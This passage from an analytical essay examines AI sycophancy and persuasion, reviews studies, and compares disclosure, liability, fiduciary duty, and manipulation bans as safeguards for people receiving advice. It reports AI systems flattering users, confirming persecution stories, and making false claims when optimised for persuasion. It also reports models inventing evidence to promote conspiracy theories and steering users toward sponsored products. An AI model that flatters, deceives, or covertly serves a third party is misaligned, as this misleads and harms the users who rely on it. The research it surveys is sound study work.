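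OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it would not help someone like Alice, whose AI assistant soothed her worries about her diet until she no longer minded eating badly.

### What users notice and what they don't

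Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, using software that classified the conversations without showing them to anyone. They searched for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote people's romantic messages for them, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Even the most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

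The researchers then examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, gave lower ratings than average, and many said they regretted it. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average.

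This suggests that approval can correct only the mistakes people notice. The evidence is limited because few users rate anything, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. For example, a person in distress might be grateful for the conversation whatever Claude said about her neighbours.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test much like the example with Maya. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose from increasingly large sets of those answers. The share of harmful answers among those it chose hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model neither favoured harmful answers nor reliably rejected them. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why it did not favour harmful ones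 the way users' raw ratings might have.

### Training a system to persuade

Developers can also train a system on how much it changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models instructed to argue for positions on political issues. For some conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion, and at every turn it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

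Other ways of making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and was 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But under this instruction only 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

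The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They think the falsehoods may be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the number of claims matters. AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to writing as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

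People in these conversations could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Whether they thought a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. Listeners' approval can't discourage false claims that they don't detect. The effects mostly faded, and among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average change had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an adviser whom people consult every week has many more chances to influence them.

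### Facts that correct and facts that mislead

Persuasive AI can also leave people better informed. In earlier experiments, talking with an AI made many people less sure of conspiracy theories they believed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why, using two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and in most conditions the AI then argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

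The AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of its replies. Even a single message tailored to the person's reasons worked. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations of about seven minutes worked even for theories about very recent events, for which little evidence was available yet.

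These results fit what people usually mean by rational persuasion, but claims that only look factual can also persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The AI arguing for the theory was supporting something people already half believed, and they thought it had better arguments, told them more that was new and was more collaborative than the AI arguing against it.

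The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before, but arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Some of the remaining effect came from true statements arranged to suggest a false conclusion, as when an adviser praises the busy street and the cooking but leaves out the rent.

In a later experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and told them to promote the theories.

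| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly declines to mislead people, although the other three models show that capability alone doesn't guarantee it.

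Avoiding flattery does not guarantee honesty either. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving the model a description of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. Yet Claude 4.6 Opus nearly always promoted a conspiracy theory when instructed to. A user therefore needs to know both whether a system will tell her what she wants to hear and whether it will mislead her on someone else's behalf. Newer models from the same companies may do better or worse in either respect.

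### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

If manipulation requires an intention, perhaps nobody manipulated ChatGPT's users that week. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended GPT-4o to flatter people into acting on impulse, and it is far from clear that the model intended anything.

Several accounts of manipulation require an intention. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Radim Belohrad's view that an influence is manipulative because the intention behind it is hidden. On such accounts, a sycophantic chatbot can mislead and harm people, but it manipulates them only if it has intentions of its own or somebody uses it to carry out theirs. A developer that discovers that its training produces flattery, and keeps the training because flattered customers return, is using the system to manipulate them even if the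 system has no mind.

Other accounts define manipulation mainly by how the influence works. The political theorist Alan Ware called an influence manipulative if its target does not know or understand how it is affecting her. Noggle's recent account instead defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. A chatbot could meet either definition without intending anything, but so could a road sign turned round by the wind, and nobody would say that the sign manipulates drivers.

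A flattering chatbot may flatter because flattery pleased people during training, whereas a road sign that points the wrong way doesn't do so because of its effect on drivers. Biologists give a similar explanation for orchids that deceive bees by resembling other bees. The orchids have no plan, but the resemblance exists because bees fall for it. We could then say that a system manipulates people if its training kept some habit because it influenced them, whether or not it gave them any reason to be influenced. This is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation as careless influence, except that a machine may be incapable of care.

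This middle position seems the most useful for judging trained systems, because researchers can investigate it without deciding whether a machine has a mind, by changing the reward and seeing whether the habit disappears. It does stretch the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", which usually implies blame, by applying the word to things it makes little sense to blame, such as an orchid.

Cohen's account allows for degrees, because an intention to operate someone like a machine is only one of several typical features of manipulation. A chatbot without intentions could therefore be a less clear case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical disputes, which feature people object to and whether it is really a problem often matter more than whether something counts as manipulation. If a chatbot hides the rent clause because users dislike bad news, Maya has a complaint whether or not we call it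 manipulation.

### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should treat users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, say that the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. They also say that if a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

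In the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Under the constitution, whether it is all right for someone to rely on Claude depends largely on whether she would endorse this on reflection. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing.

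The Model Spec's standard is based mainly on goals the user already has, which makes it close to an informed-desire view. The constitution adds reflective endorsement, a test of disclosure and an idea of flourishing that is not based only on the user's present goals. Under either document, a model would tell Unaware Maya about the lease and leave Devoted Maya free to invest once she had heard the case against it. The two might differ more over someone who is content to spend every evening talking to a chatbot. If the habit frustrates none of her goals, the Model Spec's appeal to long-term goals gives the assistant little basis for questioning it, while under the constitution, Claude should consider whether it is good for her.

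Both documents leave much to the developer. Users seldom state their long-term goals, so OpenAI's models have to infer them, and the company decides in training which inferences to reward. Anthropic has to decide what flourishing involves and what a person would endorse if she reflected. It also tells Claude to avoid paternalism, which can conflict with concern for a user's flourishing. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them even if it means well.

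Anderson and colleagues want to give users more say by having developers offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. In this mode, users could choose an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks the problem through with them, or one that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it. But people who would benefit from being challenged may never choose an assistant that challenges them, and the developer would still have to decide how to measure users' well-being.

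A written standard also has to affect how a company trains and tests its models. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its April 2025 update. OpenAI had tested whether people liked the updated model, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

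## Which arrangements tie advisers to their audience's interests?

A written standard helps Maya only if her adviser has some reason to follow it, or if she can tell when he doesn't. Governments, professions and companies have tried to bring this about by requiring advisers to disclose what they stand to gain, penalizing bad service, imposing a legal duty of loyalty, judging advisers by what clients say on reflection, and banning certain methods.

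### Telling the client about the commission

If Maya's adviser earns a commission from the restaurant's landlord, the obvious remedy is to make him tell her, so that she can discount his advice. This works only if she can correct for roughly how much the commission has changed his advice, and if telling her doesn't make his advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Listeners read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to its true value. Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. Others earned more when the listener guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some of the listeners about this. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a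 doctoral dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
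| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and that they feel less guilty about misleading listeners they have warned. The advice rose by $4, but listeners moved only about $2.50 further from it, and that $2.50 could have been due to chance. Their average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, but individual guesses were less accurate than in the other conditions.

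Coins were not an ideal test because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth and hidden conflicts cost them almost nothing. In a follow-up with 261 people, the advisers suggested prices for four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not they disclosed this. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 when they didn't disclose it and $255,000 when they did. A direct replication again found more biased advice after disclosure. On its own, the replication showed little clear effect on listeners, but with the two studies combined, listeners earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

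Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8 per cent took the ticket. That rose to 20 per cent when he recommended it, and to 42 per cent when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it. Passengers who heard about the bonus trusted him less, but they didn't want to cost him the money or imply that he was biased. A client might feel the same way about an adviser who has just explained how he is paid.

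Admitting a bias can also make an adviser seem more expert. In a study of recorded consultations about prostate cancer, 71 per cent of patients whose surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery went on to have it, compared with 26 per cent of patients whose surgeon did not. The surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed in other ways, but in a randomised experiment with an actor playing the surgeon, the admission raised the share of viewers choosing surgery from 65 to 74 per cent. Viewers took "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased" as a sign of expertise.

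Some changes in procedure help people resist bad advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest. In one of Sah's experiments, 84 per cent of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict himself, but only 52 per cent did when they heard about it from somebody else. In another, compliance fell from 88 to 50 per cent when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. But even a well-designed disclosure may achieve little. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital wrote to patients before their appointments about doctors' financial ties to industry of $20,000 or more. Most of them later knew about the ties, yet they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did. They also kept their appointments just as often, perhaps because finding another doctor is hard when you are ill.

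Readers who can judge the work and easily go elsewhere seem to use disclosures more. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that when a change in journal policy led medical researchers to disclose a conflict, colleagues cited their earlier articles less. But people can also discount advice too much after a disclosure. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which advisers gave good advice but still had to declare a conflict. It describes a "disclosure penalty" that may lead people to ignore advice worth taking.

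The effect of disclosure on advisers also varies. Sah found that it reminds them of their profession's norms, so it improves advice where the norm is to put clients first and worsens it where the norm is to make money. Deck and Tracy add, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical of the experiments that favour disclosure, because it works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Maya's adviser, by contrast, may sincerely believe that the restaurant is a good investment, despite earning a commission on it.

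The most promising use of disclosure may be to get advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid a conflict and then say that they had none. Governments can also remove a conflict directly, as Britain did when it banned commissions on most retail investment advice from 2013. An adviser who charges by the hour has no commission to gain from a particular recommendation, but still has a reason to recommend more hours.

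The content of a chatbot's disclosure notice matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Telling people beforehand about its persuasive purpose made it less persuasive. A label identifying it only as an AI can't have told them much, since 98 per cent of those who saw no label already knew that.

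Users may do better by asking for evidence than by reading warnings. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator gently steered them to it. A short counter-request from the user cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. This is easy for anyone who thinks of it, at least for flights, where a table can show the price. A table can't as easily show the risk that Maya's brother will lose interest after a year.

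### Making the adviser pay for bad service

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether she got what she needed. Car repairs, medical treatment and financial advice are examples. The seller may do too little, do too much, or charge for work he hasn't done.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, created such markets in a laboratory with 936 students. Each buyer needed either a minor or a major treatment, with equal probability, and only the seller learnt which. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. Sellers posted a price for each, and buyers decided whether to trade. If a buyer declined, both sides earned 1.6 points.

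The researchers then varied four features of the market, giving 16 combinations. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that was good enough. Under verifiability, he had to charge for the treatment he actually provided. In some markets buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and in some they could choose between four sellers. The table shows what happened when buyers could do neither.

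| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyers given too little when they needed the major treatment | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Buyer's average points | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Without liability, buyers would have done better to stay out of the market. Standard theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, because sellers would post prices that gave them no reason to cheat. At prices of 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, for example, the seller earns 4 points on either. But only about 4 per cent of posted prices equalised the seller's profit in this way. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned the seller 4 points on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, so even a seller who charged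 for the treatment he actually provided had a reason to provide too little.

Even prices that removed the temptation didn't guarantee good service. At prices of 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, sellers made 2 points either way, but they gave the major treatment to 38 per cent of buyers who needed only the minor one. This left those buyers with 2 points, the same as the seller, instead of 6. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. However, 27 per cent of sellers in the market with no safeguards gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

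Reputation increased trade when there were no safeguards, but buyers got too little about as often as before. Competition lowered prices and mostly helped buyers who were already protected by liability. Buyers averaged 4.56 points with both competition and liability, compared with 1.21 with competition alone. But with both, sellers earned less than if they had stayed out of the market, so real sellers might soon leave.

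Liability in this experiment was perfect, in that sellers could not provide too little. A real court has to establish what happened, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that it can't easily verify whether a patient is still in pain, or whether a bad result was partly the customer's fault. Real advisers are also unsure what their clients need. If Maya's adviser had to compensate clients whose restaurants failed, he would advise against every restaurant, even sound ones, because nobody would sue him over a profit they never made. It makes more sense to hold him liable for failing to read the lease, because a court can check whether he read it and he can avoid liability by doing so.

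### A duty of loyalty

Maya can't write a contract that covers everything her adviser might find in a lease. Many countries deal with this by making some advisers fiduciaries, who must by law act for the benefit of the person relying on them. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, and so are registered investment advisers in the United States. A fiduciary must take proper care, and he may not profit from his position or let his interests conflict with his client's unless she knows the facts and consents.

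Courts can enforce this duty even when nobody has been harmed. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor used information he had gained while acting for the trust to buy shares in a company it partly owned. He acted honestly, and the trust also made money, but he still had to hand over his profit, less an allowance for his work. The rule removes much of the temptation by taking away the gain, and the client doesn't have to prove what better advice would have been worth.

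There is some evidence that such duties help. The economists Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities (a kind of retirement investment) in American states with different rules, and found that a fiduciary duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the exception for consent can allow conflicts of interest to continue. If the client only has to agree after hearing about the commission, the duty has the same weaknesses as disclosure, including her reluctance to seem suspicious.

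In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries". He argued that platforms, like doctors and lawyers, learn a great deal about people who depend on them and can't see what they do with that information. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors made a related proposal for "AI loyalty", which asked designers to consider whose interests a system serves and make this clear to its users.

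Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that a platform's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. A doctor's income may occasionally conflict with her patient's health, but a company that sells ads makes money all day by holding its users' attention. They argued that a duty of loyalty compatible with that business would mean very little. Balkin's supporters can reply that companies must obey the law before they pursue profits, so a strict enough duty would force them to change how they make money. That seems right in principle, but it implies that the strictness of the duty matters more than its name.

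Such a duty could apply even where harm is hard to prove, as a recent experiment shows. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for books, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. As *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results from 2,012 participants, a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could either keep the book or take a dollar, the researchers found no significant evidence that those the chatbot had steered valued their books less. A law that required proof of harm would hardly apply to this chatbot, but a fiduciary in its position would still have to explain why he was working for the publisher.

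Requiring advisers to be loyal doesn't settle what they should be loyal to. In practice, fiduciary law relies heavily on clients' stated goals, which suits Devoted Maya. A financial adviser who ignored her considered wishes would have trouble defending himself by claiming he had served her true flourishing.

### Asking people what they want on reflection

Developers and platforms can also change what they measure. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what people responded to with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent looking.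 They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, people valued the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets, but they valued its political choices less. Those political tweets were angrier, and the algorithm's selection as a whole contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents and left readers thinking worse of them. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 users of X, as Twitter is now called, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) linked the algorithm's mismatch with users' stated values to tensions within the users' own engagement.

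Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if the ten tweets they said they most wanted had come first. This selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. People apparently endorse some of their partisanship when asked about it calmly. The researchers could reduce the hostility by favoring the less hostile of two tweets that a user wanted equally, but that meant deciding for users that hostility was bad.

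The new ranking was also only calculated, not tested by having people use it for a month, and it drew on only about twenty tweets. Platforms have fewer survey answers than clicks, and companies that sell advertising may not want a feed that people value more but look at less. But experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back, so giving people a feed they value doesn't always conflict with a company's interests.

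These answers took more thought than a click, but people gave them no later. A developer could instead wait to collect ratings until people had seen how the advice turned out. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained AI shopping assistants on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase, rather than straight after the conversation. In a study with human users, people achieved their goals more often with these assistants than with conventionally trained ones, and were more satisfied.

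Shopping suits this method because a buyer soon finds out if a television lacks the feature she wanted. But to simulate Maya at eighty, the developer would have to predict what happened to the restaurant and her relationship with her brother, and decide how she would feel about both. A company could wait for the real result, but by then it would have replaced the model many times. A later rating is also an endorsement after the fact, so it can't show that an adviser has changed what the client cares about.

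### Forbidding manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The main ban applies when four conditions hold.

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
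4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

A related rule, with a similar harm condition, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both rules have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and several countries missed the deadline for naming their authorities.

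The ban applies if distorting people's decisions is either the aim or the effect, so it can reach a developer who never meant to do so. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, which could matter for flattery learnt from users' ratings. But because of the harm condition, it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that lied to Tonya to keep her away from an abusive partner, or one that talked people into books they liked well enough. Older European consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive selling, doesn't require significant harm and may cover some of what the ban misses.

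Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, proposes starting with the person's rights instead. He thinks we should now recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, but he is more cautious about a legal one, because a general law against manipulation could be vague and forbid too much. He would begin by banning the worst practices. As The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025) points out, many countries already protect people from fraud and some deception. The new right would also cover companies that get people's money by exploiting their biases, even if they don't lie, for example by offering a subscription that takes one click to start but hours to cancel.

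In *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein compares such practices to theft, since the company takes something that the person hasn't really agreed to give. He adds that followers of Kant and people who care only about welfare can both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, for different reasons. The comparison works well for hidden fees but less well for a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says, since the user may enjoy the conversation and pay nothing.

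Neither approach would help Maya much with an adviser who praises the busy street and leaves out the rent. If he is human, the AI Act doesn't apply to him, and a ban on particular sales tricks may not cover leases. His duty of care, if he has one, would help her more.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What it mainly changes | Who chooses the standard | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
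| Disclosure | The audience's evidence | The audience | Advisers exaggerate, and clients feel pressed or reassured |
| Liability | The adviser's incentives | Courts and regulators | Nobody can prove the result, or advisers become too cautious |
| Duty of loyalty | The adviser's incentives | The client's stated goals, as courts read them | Clients consent to conflicts, or the adviser serves two masters |
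| Considered or later ratings | What the adviser gains by pleasing people | The audience, answering the designer's questions | Results arrive too late, or the advice has changed the judge |
| Bans on manipulation | The adviser's choice of methods | Legislators | Harm is hard to prove, and milder methods stay legal |

On this evidence, I would rely least on disclosure, at least when the adviser makes it himself and the client can't easily go elsewhere, because it leaves the hardest part of the work to the client. Liability did far more in the laboratory, but only because the experimenters had already defined a good result and could recognise it every time. Where a court can do the same, as with an unread lease or a hidden commission, Maya should probably want liability and a duty of loyalty before more information.

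Some arrangements rely on a regulator or designer, who has to take a side in disputes that philosophers haven't settled. Suppose a regulator counts the loss of retirement savings as harm and judges advisers by how many of their clients suffer it. Unaware Maya's adviser will have a strong reason to mention the rent clause. Devoted Maya's adviser will have just as strong a reason to keep pressing her after she has understood everything, or to refuse to help her. The regulator could exempt clients who have made an informed choice, but advisers would then have a reason to get clients to sign statements that their choice was informed.
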